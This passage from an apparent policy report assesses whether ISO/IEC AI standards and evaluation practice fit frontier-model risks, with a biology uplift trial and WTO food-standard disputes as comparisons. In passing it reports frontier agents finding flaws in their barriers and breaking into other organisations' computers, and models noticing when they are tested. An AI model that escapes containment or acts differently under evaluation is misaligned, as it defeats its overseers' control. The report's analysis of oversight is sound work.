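But OpenAI did have barriers, and its agents found flaws in them, whereas an industrial press does not search for gaps in its light curtain. TR 5469 covers malicious inputs and attacks on AI models, and BSI says the new TS 22440 series will include general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. In both descriptions, the AI system is the target of an attack, but the developer of a frontier agent also has to treat the agent as a possible attacker.

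Part 1 of TS 22440 will contain requirements, so it could impose stronger obligations than the other documents. However, according to DIN's *Functional safety and AI systems*, TS 22440 covers AI in or around safety-related functions, and companies should use it alongside existing functional safety standards. A developer of a general chatbot or coding agent could reasonably conclude that it does not apply until someone connects the model to a machine that can hurt people.

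### Standards written for other machines

It is somewhat unfair to criticise these documents for not anticipating agents that break into other companies' computers, because standards on human oversight come from a tradition concerned with making machines usable and understandable. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes the main concerns about AI in this tradition as opaque decisions, bias, poor interfaces and people who trust automation too readily. These are still sensible priorities for a hospital or a factory.

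The documents also contain a good deal that frontier developers could use. Terms such as "safe state", "control point" and "transfer of control" would let a developer, an outside tester and a regulator agree on what went wrong in an incident. TS 8200 encourages designers to decide in advance who can intervene and how, and to test that the intervention works.

Some of the 2026 failures were of this ordinary kind. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider that decision soon enough as models improved. Anthropic's test environments were connected to the internet when they should not have been. In hindsight, a thorough engineering review might have caught either problem without any theory of machine deception.

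The reply is weaker for problems that appear only after testing. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before deployment cannot be the main protection against loss of control. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them live, handling incidents and repeatedly renewing permission to operate. TS 8200 is compatible with this approach because it applies throughout a system's life. SC 42 has also nearly finished a standard on AI system logging and has an early-stage project on incident reports.

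A regulator could therefore borrow the standards' vocabulary and their practice of testing controls, but would have to write the demanding requirements itself. These might include independent monitoring during internal tests, barriers that assume the model will try to escape, and a rule on what happens when a model deceives its testers. Under the reasoning in the palm oil case, TS 8200 could be relevant to a law that required a working way to interrupt a model, but much less relevant to one that barred the release of models that deceive their testers.

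## How rigorous are the evaluations these standards call for?

SC 42's testing documents help a developer plan, run and describe its tests, but the developer decides what to test for and which results are good enough. None of the documents sets a pass mark for a dangerous capability, and most of the work on generative AI is still in draft.

### What SC 42 has written on testing

The main work is the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. Two other projects cover performance measurement and quality vocabulary. The table gives the latest status of each from the catalogues of ISO and national standards bodies, including the entries ISO/IEC (2026) for Part 3 and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* for Part 7.

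| Document | Subject | Latest status | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing | Published November 2025 | None in the contents list |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft (August 2026) | Unlikely; its scope is guidance |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Early project (August 2026) | Unlikely; its scope is guidance |
| TS 42119-8 | Generative text systems | Working draft (June 2026) | Unlikely; the proposal excludes specific numbers |
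| 4213 | Performance measurement | Published 2022; broader version at enquiry (June 2026) | None in the 2022 contents list |
| 25059 | Quality model | Published 2023; vote on the new draft closed March 2026 | None in the new draft's contents list |

Part 2 applies an older series on software testing to AI. Testers use a system's risks to choose which tests to run, according to the abstract (ISO/IEC, 2025). This is sensible, but like ISO/IEC 23894, it depends on someone having listed the right risks. The preview of the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) shows about one page on identifying risks and twelve on test approaches.

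Part 3 covers formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system), simulation and evaluation. MLCommons announced that Part 3 had reached the publication stage and that it cites MLCommons benchmarks as examples. But the first final draft went back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and its successor was still a draft in August 2026.

Part 8 is the most relevant to frontier models because it covers chatbots and other systems that turn a text prompt into text. Singapore proposed it. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a government press release, calls it the first international standard of its kind and says it should make test results easier to reproduce and compare. The proposal, which ISO/IEC circulated for comment through BSI, describes a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that would leave out details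 such as a minimum number of prompts.

The risks named in the proposal include hallucination, toxicity, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. The proposal also describes red teaming as a way to find potential for misuse, so a tester could use Part 8 to check whether a model will help with weapons. However, it limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts and covers only text inputs and outputs, which makes it a poor fit for agents like the ones that broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026.

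### Exact rules for a different problem

TS 4213 is the most exact of these documents. It deals with classifiers, which sort things into categories as a spam filter does. Its official preview, ISO/IEC (2022), contains some firm requirements. For instance, test data must not overlap with training data, and developers must not use information from the test set to adjust a model's settings. The document also covers baselines and statistical significance.

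A developer could fail these requirements, which shows that SC 42 can write strict rules about evaluation. But the rules only address whether a score is trustworthy and don't set a minimum score. According to ISO/IEC, the replacement for TS 4213 adds regression, clustering and recommendation. It still leaves out most of what people use a chatbot for.

TS 4213 also recommends that test data represent the system's intended use. This is right for a spam filter, but the questions in a test for biological misuse should come from someone determined to use the model in a way the developer never intended.

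ISO/IEC 25059 lists the qualities an AI system can have, so that a developer can check whether its requirements are complete. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, a sample of the new draft, defines functional correctness as the degree to which a product gives correct results with the precision needed. A model that reliably gave accurate instructions for growing a pathogen would do very well on this. It should do badly on another listed quality, the mitigation of societal and ethical risk, but the developer has to decide how to measure that and how much is enough. In a draft of the first edition, ISO/IEC (2022) acknowledged that anyone evaluating a system must first specify the requirements and the measures.

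### What a sound test needs

Before it changed its name in February 2025, the British AI institute described its methods in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Together with later work, this suggests six things to look for in a test of a dangerous capability:

- A threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm and how the AI would help. If the worry is a novice, the prompts should resemble a novice's.
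- Strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance. Testers can improve the prompts, train the model further, give it tools or get around its safeguards. A lazy test can make a dangerous model look harmless.
- A human baseline. A score of 40% means little until someone knows how well people do with only a search engine.
- Reported uncertainty, because a small test can miss a large effect.
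- A check on whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.
- Independent access, so that somebody without a stake in the release can look for what the developer missed.

The best document to compare with SC 42's work is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). NAAIMES is a network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, but not China. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the document in July as the network's first best-practice guidance.

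| Element | SC 42's documents | The network's document |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Part 2 chooses tests by risk | Evaluators define what they measure, drawing on threat models where useful |
| Elicitation | No heading in the previews of Part 2 or TS 4213 | A detailed procedure |
| Human baseline | TS 4213 covers baselines for classifiers | Recommended for comparisons, with attention to the baseline's own reliability |
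| Uncertainty | TS 4213 covers significance tests | Standard errors or intervals with every result |
| Behaviour when tested | No heading in the previews of Part 2 or TS 4213 | Report any sign that the model noticed |
| Independent access | No heading in the previews of Part 2 or TS 4213 | Written for outside evaluators, but gives them no right of access |

The network's guidance on elicitation is specific. For an evaluator with 200 questions about dangerous biology, the network suggests using a handful to explore how the model responds and about 150 to improve the prompts and settings. The remaining 50 or so stay unseen until the final test. Otherwise the prompts might work only on the questions used to develop them, and the score would be too high. The network also recommends recording every change made and whether the model's safeguards were on.

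Even if the model answers none of the 50 correctly, the result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a model that could answer almost 6% of such questions. The evaluator would need to ask about 300 questions, and get no correct answers, to lower that figure to 1%. The minimum number of prompts, which the proposal for Part 8 treats as a detail to leave out, therefore greatly affects what a test can show.

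The network acknowledges that little is known about test awareness. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested, and evaluators should report this. A model may also detect a test without writing that it has, and researchers are still working out how to measure this.

But the network's document leaves out a lot that matters for catastrophic risk, including red teaming, expert assessment, tests of how models tend to behave and studies of how much AI helps people. It covers agents only briefly, though the network plans to address them next. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it has no pass marks either.

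The remaining testing is roughly the first of UK AISI's three tiers. This tier consists of automated tests that take a few days and show what to examine more closely. The second adds manual work and some red teaming, and the third and most intensive can include studies with human participants. UK AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. The network's document is clearly more useful than SC 42's for running such tests on a frontier model, but a developer could follow it perfectly and still not know whether its model makes an attack more likely.

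### 153 novices in a laboratory

Researchers can test directly whether AI helps novices by giving it to some of them and comparing their results with those of the rest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

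The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that model the core steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This difference of one person is very weak evidence by itself. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or making success more than two and a half times as likely.

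The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial was too small. At the internet group's success rate, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

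The trial had a clear threat model, a good baseline and honest reporting of uncertainty. It was weaker on elicitation, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. The researchers were fairly independent. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents frontier developers, was one of two funders and had a seat on the advisory board, but no authority over the design.

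The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 had no dramatic effect. It doesn't show that those models were safe, and it is even weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

### Would any standard require this trial?

No ISO or IEC document requires a developer to run a trial like this. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice of tests to the developer. A tester following Part 2 might choose such a trial after listing biological misuse as a risk. Part 8 will cover benchmarks and red teaming, which test the model, whereas this trial tested people. The network's document also excludes such studies, though it refers evaluators to guidance from RAND, an American research organisation.

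The standards would help even less once the results came in. They would allow one developer to conclude that AI made no significant difference and release its model with light safeguards. They would also allow a more cautious developer with the same results to keep strong safeguards, because the trial had not ruled out a large increase in risk.

TS 4213 might even encourage the first reading. Its contents list includes Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used on their main result, but has no heading on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. A developer could run the trial with 20 novices, find no significant difference and record the risk as low. ISO/IEC 42001's requirement for valid results does not specify how many novices are enough.

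A stricter rule would require the developer to show that any increase in risk is small. For example, a regulator could accept a trial only if the upper end of the confidence interval was below 1.5. The 2025 trial would fail because its upper end was 2.62.

Trials under this rule would be expensive, though. If about 6% of novices succeeded with or without AI, a trial would need roughly 3,000 of them to have an 80% chance of passing. A regulator would probably have to use easier tasks or measure partial progress, and someone would then have to decide how much extra progress was too much. According to UK AISI, the French institute in the network has suggested a useful first step, which is for evaluators to settle beforehand which decision their work will inform and which results would change it.

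### An auditor and an embedded evaluator

Outside evaluators can make these judgements better if a developer gives them enough access. In October and November 2026, two frontier developers gave some evaluators much more access than a management-system audit normally involves.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

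OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In the earlier example, a developer tests its model with 200 dangerous questions. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would mainly check that the developer had followed its own procedure. An embedded evaluator with suitable access could try to trick the model into answering, ask whether the questions matched a realistic threat, and tell the public if the test was poor. The rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006 do not give auditors this role.

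The audit has some advantages over embedded evaluation. It follows a published list of requirements, so customers can roughly compare certificates from different companies, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. The embedded evaluators instead work under terms agreed with each developer, and the scope at OpenAI may leave out something important.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because an examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank. METR can publish a critical report, but it cannot stop a release.

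ISO and IEC could make this kind of access more common. According to OIML, their draft ISO/IEC 42007 gives guidance on designing certification and testing schemes for AI. A government could use that guidance to build a scheme that gives evaluators the right to test the model and publish their findings. But the draft is only a "high-level framework", according to its title, so the government would probably have to add those rights itself.

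### Is the science too young to standardise?

A defender of SC 42 can argue that nobody knows enough yet to write detailed rules. Before February 2025, UK AISI thought the science was too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system was safe. According to UK AISI, the network still considered in February 2026 that evaluators had "yet to settle on best practice" for whole AI systems, as opposed to models. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, adds that annual certificates soon become outdated when companies update their models every week.

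The novice trial supports this argument. When the trial began, models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks, and specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. A committee that used those benchmarks or forecasts to set a pass mark in early 2025 would have relied on a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory.

There are good reasons not to fix a question set or a score in an ISO document now, but they apply much less to the basic practices in the network's document. Whatever the next generation of models can do, evaluators will still need to keep some questions unseen, report their uncertainty, compare AI with a human baseline and disclose whether safeguards were on. TS 4213 already requires the first of these practices for classifiers.

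Part 8 would be the natural place to do the same for generative AI. SC 42 intends it to contain requirements as well as guidance. The proposal came from Singapore, which belongs to the network, and it draws on the work of the government institutes. A clause could require developers to state the smallest effect their test could reliably detect, without setting a number that might go out of date. This would make it much harder to present a trial of 20 novices as evidence of safety.

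Better science won't completely settle where to set the pass mark. Even if a perfect trial established that a model makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed, someone would still have to decide whether the public should accept that increase in return for the model's benefits. A government has a better claim to make that decision than a committee of testing experts.

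## Would using these standards as the benchmark hold safety rules down or raise them?

Making ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory for AI developers could raise safety rules in one country and hold them down in another. In a country with no AI rules, developers would now have to keep records, assign responsibilities and consider foreseeable misuse. But a government that had been planning to test whether models can help with biological weapons might drop the plan because the standard doesn't require such tests.

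People who have the first country in mind see the standard as a shared minimum that governments can add to. Those who worry about the second fear lock-in, in which an early standard remains the benchmark after better practice exists. The AI standards are too new to provide much direct evidence either way. But trade law has given international food standards a similar role since 1995, and the results there are fairly clear.

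### Copying the standard to avoid a complaint

A government that fears a WTO complaint might adopt the international standard and go no further, even if it would probably win the case. It may be unable to afford years of litigation, or it may want something more valuable from the complaining country.

Public evidence of such decisions is rare, but food disputes are easier to study because some governments had strict rules before the international standards existed. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which wrote the standard in EC–Sardines, also sets limits on veterinary drug residues in meat. In two of its votes, countries that had banned a drug completely had to decide whether to accept a limit above zero.

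### EC–Hormones

The European Communities banned growth hormones for farm animals in 1988, and the ban also covered imported meat. In July 1995, Codex delegates voted 33 to 29 in a secret ballot to adopt residue limits for such hormones (Bevilaqua, *The Codex Alimentarius Commission and its Influence*). That October, a British minister told Parliament that Codex's limits did not bind its members (Hansard, 1995).

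The minister was right, but exporters could still cite the limits in their favour. The United States complained to the WTO in January 1996, and Canada followed. The Independent reported that European agriculture ministers kept the ban and tightened controls and penalties, and that only Britain wanted to let farmers use the hormones.

In January 1998, the Appellate Body reversed two of the panel's three main conclusions, which CORDIS's *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones* presents as a European victory. The ruling confirmed that a country may aim for more protection than Codex offers. But the Europeans lost on the remaining point because they had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment.

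One of the panel's scientific advisers estimated the risk from the added oestrogen at between zero and one in a million, according to the WTO's report of the appeal. The Appellate Body decided this opinion could not justify the ban because it did not come from studies of hormone residues in meat.

The EU kept the ban anyway. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against European goods worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada against goods worth C$11.3 million. The American retaliation came to about 31 cents a year for each EU resident, though the makers of the targeted products, such as Roquefort cheese, bore much of the cost. The EU and the United States settled in 2009, with the EU agreeing to import more beef from untreated cattle, and the ban is still in force.

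### The ractopamine vote

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. In July 2012 Codex adopted residue limits for it by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) gives the limits as 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 of liver and 90 of kidney.

An international expert committee had found that these levels would not affect human health. The European Food Safety Authority thought there was too little data to rule out a risk, as The Cattle Site's *EU Stands Firm on Ractopamine after Codex Decision* (2012) explains. China, India and Russia also opposed the standard, according to *Ractopamine* (2012), an EU Council note. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the vote a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests because it made the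 bans easier to challenge.

| Market | Rule before the vote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Ban, including imports | Kept the ban |
| China | Ban | Kept the ban |
| Taiwan | Ban | Allowed 10 micrograms per kilogram in beef from 2012, and residues in pork from 2021 |
| United States | Limits of 30 micrograms per kilogram in beef muscle and 50 in pork muscle | Kept its limits, which are looser than Codex's |

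Russia tightened its rules in December 2012 and began requiring exporters to show that their meat was free of the drug. The vote did not lead to a WTO ruling against any of the bans.

Taiwan is the best example of a government giving way. Soon after the Codex vote, it published a draft rule allowing residues in imported beef (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*). Taiwan belongs to the WTO but not to Codex, so it had no vote on the limits. However, the United States had also been holding up trade talks over beef, so Taiwan might have changed its rule anyway.

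The United States had campaigned for the international standard, yet its own limits allowed three times as much residue in beef and five times as much in pork as the standard did. No trade rule made it tighten them. This fits Fontanelli's argument that trade law uses standards to restrain countries with strict rules but does nothing about countries with lax ones.

A strict rule in a large market can also change what exporters do. In October 2019, the American meat companies JBS USA and Tyson announced that they would go further than Codex required and stop accepting pigs raised on ractopamine, so that they could sell more pork to China.

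### How the food safety agreement differs

These disputes came under the WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers risks from food, pests and disease. A rule on AI models would not come under it, and the TBT Agreement treats strict rules differently.

| Question | SPS Agreement | TBT Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose standards count? | For food, those of Codex, which it names | Those of any body that meets its tests |
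| What does a government gain by following one? | A panel deems the rule necessary and presumes that it complies with the SPS Agreement and GATT | A panel presumes only that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade |
| When can a government be stricter? | When it has a scientific justification and a risk assessment | When the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim |
| What if the science is incomplete? | It can act provisionally while it looks for more evidence | No special provision, but panels consider the available science |

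The EU lost the hormones case because it failed to meet a duty to base its rule on a risk assessment. The TBT Agreement has no such general duty, and the EU–Palm Oil panel accepted a reasonable basis for regulating a risk that is hard to measure. This should help a government whose evidence on biological misuse consists partly of expert estimates. A strict AI rule therefore probably faces less legal risk than the food cases suggest.

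These cases may still be a good guide to the politics. The EU could withstand about a decade of retaliation, and China could make exporters change their methods. A small country that wants access to frontier models, and needs something else from the developer's home government, is more like Taiwan.

### A certificate as proof of care

Lock-in can also happen through companies. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) points out that following a standard can protect a company in lawsuits and lower its insurance premiums. A company that has paid for a certificate then has a reason to want courts, customers and regulators to treat the certificate as enough.

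The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that regional standards should be "wherever possible identical to" international ones such as ISO's. It also suggests that governments could accept conformance with a standard as "sufficient for meeting regulatory requirements", though it adds that standards are no substitute for governments. If a government accepted both suggestions and chose ISO/IEC 42001, a developer could meet its legal duties without anyone outside the company testing its models.

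The money companies spend on a standard makes it harder to replace. Cihon reports that certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, can cost more than $100,000 per facility, and that there were over 360,000 certificates in 2017. If even a tenth of those certificates cost $100,000 each, companies spent $3.6 billion on them. Consultants and certifiers have probably also built their businesses around the standard.

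AI standards are a long way from this, according to interviews that Roberts and Ziosi published in June 2025. They interviewed people who write standards, people in competing bodies such as industry consortia, and people who use standards in companies and governments. They chose this mix because standards writers have an interest in producing more standards. The interviews covered existing AI standards, how well these suit advanced AI, and who should fill the gaps.

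Interviewees said that most international AI standards had few adopters, though ISO/IEC 42001 was beginning to be an exception. Many felt overwhelmed by the number of competing documents and doubted the value of certifying a language model that might change shortly afterwards. In some industries a few dominant buyers can require their suppliers to get certified, but AI developers sell to so many kinds of customer that no buyer has that power over them.

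This form of lock-in is plausible but not yet strong. It would become stronger if a law made certification a complete defence, which Colorado's never did.

### What nearly everyone can accept

A committee that needs broad agreement may settle on a text that nobody strongly dislikes. For example, Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that standards bodies expect members to put their disagreements in technical terms, so members who disagree about values tend to agree on a procedure instead.

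Fairness is a good example. Under the American "four-fifths rule", an employer that hires 50% of male applicants may attract suspicion if it hires fewer than 40% of female applicants. One interviewee said that an AI standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. An ISO and IEC report on bias avoids the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not dealing directly with fairness.

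The acceptable probability of a catastrophe is also a question of values, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it to the company. But Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness partly as an example of a contested subject, and did not intend their results to hold for all of AI. Governments disagree much less about keeping biological weapons from terrorists than about fairness. Consensus can also produce demanding numerical limits when the evidence is good, as the failure rates in IEC 61508 show.

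ISO's voting rules can block both weak and strict standards. Codex can adopt a standard by a simple majority, and it adopted its standards on hormones and ractopamine with 53% and 51% of the vote, excluding abstentions. Neither would have passed at ISO, where a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. This rule protects a strict country from a bare majority that wants a weak standard, but it also lets a minority block a strict one. If 40 national bodies voted on a draft that required outside testing for dangerous capabilities, 11 could defeat it.

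Giving standards legal weight may make such fights more common. Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, describes early Codex as a club of senior officials who sought consensus. After Codex was linked to the WTO in 1995, potential trade disputes overshadowed its work and members increasingly decided matters by majority vote. The Council of the EU (2012) regretted that Codex had adopted the ractopamine limits by a margin of two votes. SC 42 could become similarly divided if governments began citing its standards against each other, and a bare majority would not be enough to break a deadlock.

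### Three years to write, two months to go out of date

ISO/IEC 42001 comes up for review in 2028. If SC 42 then decided to revise it and took as long as it did on the first edition, the new text would appear in 2031. Roberts and Ziosi say an ISO standard usually takes 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO has faster procedures, but they are still slow compared with AI development, and they leave less time to catch a text that favours the company behind it.

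Attempts to include more people have sometimes slowed the work further. Some interviewees complained that newcomers, many of whom could not attend regularly, reopened questions that the group had almost settled.

Researchers who want an international AI treaty favor much shorter review periods. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals to regulate models above a certain amount of training computation. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and another group of researchers suggests revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

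Slow revision does more damage to specific standards than to general ones. A requirement to "consider foreseeable misuse" will be as valid in 2031 as it was in 2023, but a list of dangerous biology skills, or a set of questions to test for them, could be obsolete before the committee finishes voting on it. The specific standards that would do the most to reduce catastrophic risk are therefore also the most likely to hold practice back later.

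SC 42 could reduce this problem by putting lasting duties in the standard and leaving test methods to institutions that can update them quickly. Roberts and Ziosi recommend this division of labour, but in 2025 they found that standards bodies had only weak ties to the government AI institutes that develop such methods. Singapore's proposal for a standard on testing generative AI draws on those institutes' work, which suggests that the ties are growing stronger.

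### Who does the writing

SC 42 had 45 participating and 25 observing countries when Roberts and Ziosi wrote, and one interviewee called its AI work the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. But richer countries sent larger delegations and spoke more, while members from the Global South often abstained. Charities and small companies were also under-represented. One person estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process.

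Large technology companies can pay people to work on standards full time. One interviewee contrasted experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours. Some companies also place staff on several countries' national committees, where they can influence each country's vote.

Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from standards work because they had no tradition of it and little reason to learn it. Chatbots, unlike telephone networks, can function without common standards. The standards may therefore be vague on dangerous capabilities more because expertise was missing than because frontier developers lobbied to weaken them, though outsiders cannot easily check this.

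National influence is somewhat easier to see. China is leading work on 78 international AI standards, according to a November report by the state news agency Xinhua, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (Wang, 2026). Twenty-nine cover general subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness, and 49 cover applications such as smart cities and manufacturing. China also has almost 400 experts registered in ISO and IEC work on AI, according to Economic Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026). One official said China had moved from active participation to leadership.

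The total comes from the Chinese government and includes unfinished projects. It also covers ISO and IEC committees other than SC 42, so it does not show what share of SC 42's work China leads. China also cannot publish a standard alone, because its drafts have to pass the same votes as everyone else's.

Leading a project does give a country influence over which subjects the committees spend time on, and 63% of China's projects are about applications. China's project closest to safety is guidance on the risks of generative AI, which it is drafting with several other countries. People's Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) lists deepfakes and model poisoning (corrupting a model through its training) among the risks covered. China has also proposed a security standard for companies that run large language models as a service. Both projects address real problems, but neither comes close to testing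 whether a model can help make a pathogen.

Economic Daily also reports that EU bodies have adopted a China-led standard on data quality as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. This would be a notable success for China, but the EU's own dataset standard for the AI Act is still in development, and following the Chinese-led text does not yet give a company a presumption of conformity.

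### The case for a common floor

In April 2019, when SC 42 was less than two years old, Cihon made the first full case for using international standards to govern AI. Cihon's main worry was a race to the bottom, in which countries compete for AI companies by regulating them less. Cihon acknowledged that researchers seldom observe such races, but thought the stakes in AI could make one more likely.

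Cihon argued that international standards would help because there are already ways to spread them. Governments can write them into law or procurement contracts, and multinational companies can require their suppliers to follow them. By 2017, organisations in 159 countries had certificates for ISO 27001, the information security standard. Many of those countries could not have written and enforced an equivalent rule themselves.

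Something similar could be useful for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference and outside experts, assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks at the end of August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

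ISO's current texts only partly meet these needs. ISO/IEC 42001 would give a company in such a country a process for recording and correcting failures. But these countries are weakest on evaluation and incident sharing, where SC 42's work is still vague or unfinished.

Reaching many companies also matters less for catastrophic risk than for ordinary harms, because only a few companies train frontier models. It would matter more if dangerous capabilities spread to models that anyone can download and modify. A company in almost any country could then remove a model's safeguards, and a minimum standard might be the only rule it had encountered.

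Cihon also argued that a modest agreement can lead to a more demanding one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set up a framework for protecting the ozone layer, and two years later the Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that damaged it. If rival countries agreed on terms and basic procedures for AI, they might come to trust each other enough to agree on tests. SC 42 has both American and Chinese members, whereas the network of government AI institutes does not include China.

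A later AI standard could also spread faster than the first, because certifiers already have trained auditors and companies already have staff who know how to prepare for an audit. ISO/IEC 42001 had a similar advantage because it shares its structure with ISO 27001. If SC 42 published strict requirements on capability testing, certifiers could build on the existing certification system, though they would need auditors with very different skills.

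In the ozone case, though, a strict national rule came first and helped to raise the international one. Cihon recounts that American regulation led the chemical company DuPont to lobby for a global agreement, so that its foreign competitors would face similar rules. If the United States had dropped its rule because the international text required less, DuPont would have had no such reason to lobby.

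### How Cihon's argument has held up

| Cihon in 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|
| Leading AI labs are absent from standards work | Still largely true of OpenAI in 2025, according to Roberts and Ziosi |
| SC 42 is likely to matter more than the engineers' association IEEE, the other body writing AI standards | Probably right, since legislators and frontier developers cite ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Companies will not adopt safety standards for basic research without outside pressure | Mostly right about ISO, but developers wrote their own frontier safety frameworks |
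| A large market can spread a standard by putting it into law | Not yet for ISO's main AI standards, because the EU wrote its own on the most important subjects |
| WTO rules could help prevent a race to the bottom | No sign of this in AI, and the United States kept looser ractopamine limits than Codex |

Cihon also observed that most of ISO's work on AI standards aimed at market efficiency, while most of IEEE's aimed at ethics. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) made the same point five years later.

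The argument is weakest on trade law. Cihon noted that a new international standard can expose existing national laws to challenge, and counted this as a way to spread good practice, but lock-in would work through the same challenges. Cihon conceded that the TBT Agreement does not oblige a country to regulate at all, so the pressure falls on countries that already have rules, especially strict ones.

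The practical part of Cihon's argument has proved more accurate. Cihon expected standards to improve safety only if people who cared about safety joined the committees, and warned that companies would have little commercial reason to adopt standards for work that was far from becoming a product. Both points help explain why SC 42 has written a lot about management and data but little about dangerous capabilities.

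### When each outcome is likelier

The effect depends largely on how the law is worded. If the law requires ISO/IEC 42001 and also requires developers to pass the government's tests, the standard is a floor. If it treats certification as compliance, the standard becomes a ceiling, at least for developers who only want to meet the minimum.

The effect also depends on what rules a country already has or plans. A country without AI rules has little to lose by adopting the standard, unless officials then decide that the problem is solved. A country planning stricter rules has more to lose, particularly if it is small and depends on the developer's home country for trade or security. It could partly protect itself by acting with larger markets, since a developer can more easily leave one small country than a group that includes the EU.

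A specific but weak standard may hold rules down more than a vague one. Suppose SC 42 published a standard on testing AI models for biological risk that let a developer ask 20 easy questions and do no red teaming. An exporting country would then have a much stronger argument against a stricter national test than it has now under ISO/IEC 42001. A demanding standard on the same subject would help a small country defend its law and save it the work of designing its own test.

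It therefore matters who helps draft the standards and when they join. Experts from frontier developers and government institutes can add requirements that a generalist committee would miss if they join while the text is still open. After publication, they may have to argue against a document that dozens of countries have approved and companies have paid to follow.

Governments can write laws that limit the effect of slow revisions to standards. A law that cites only the 2023 edition of a standard will keep that edition in use until legislators amend the law. A law can instead require the standard's management duties and, separately, tests that are at least state of the art, as the EU's Code of Practice does. The tests can then improve even if the standard doesn't change.

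## Who else is writing frontier AI standards, and would trade law recognise them?

Frontier developers, an industry foundation and two governments are working on standards for the most capable AI models. Much of this work began in 2026 and very little is finished. None of these groups would clearly count as an international standardising body under the TBT Agreement, because US–Tuna II requires such a body to be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. But ISO and IEC could adopt these groups' standards, as they have done with other outside texts.

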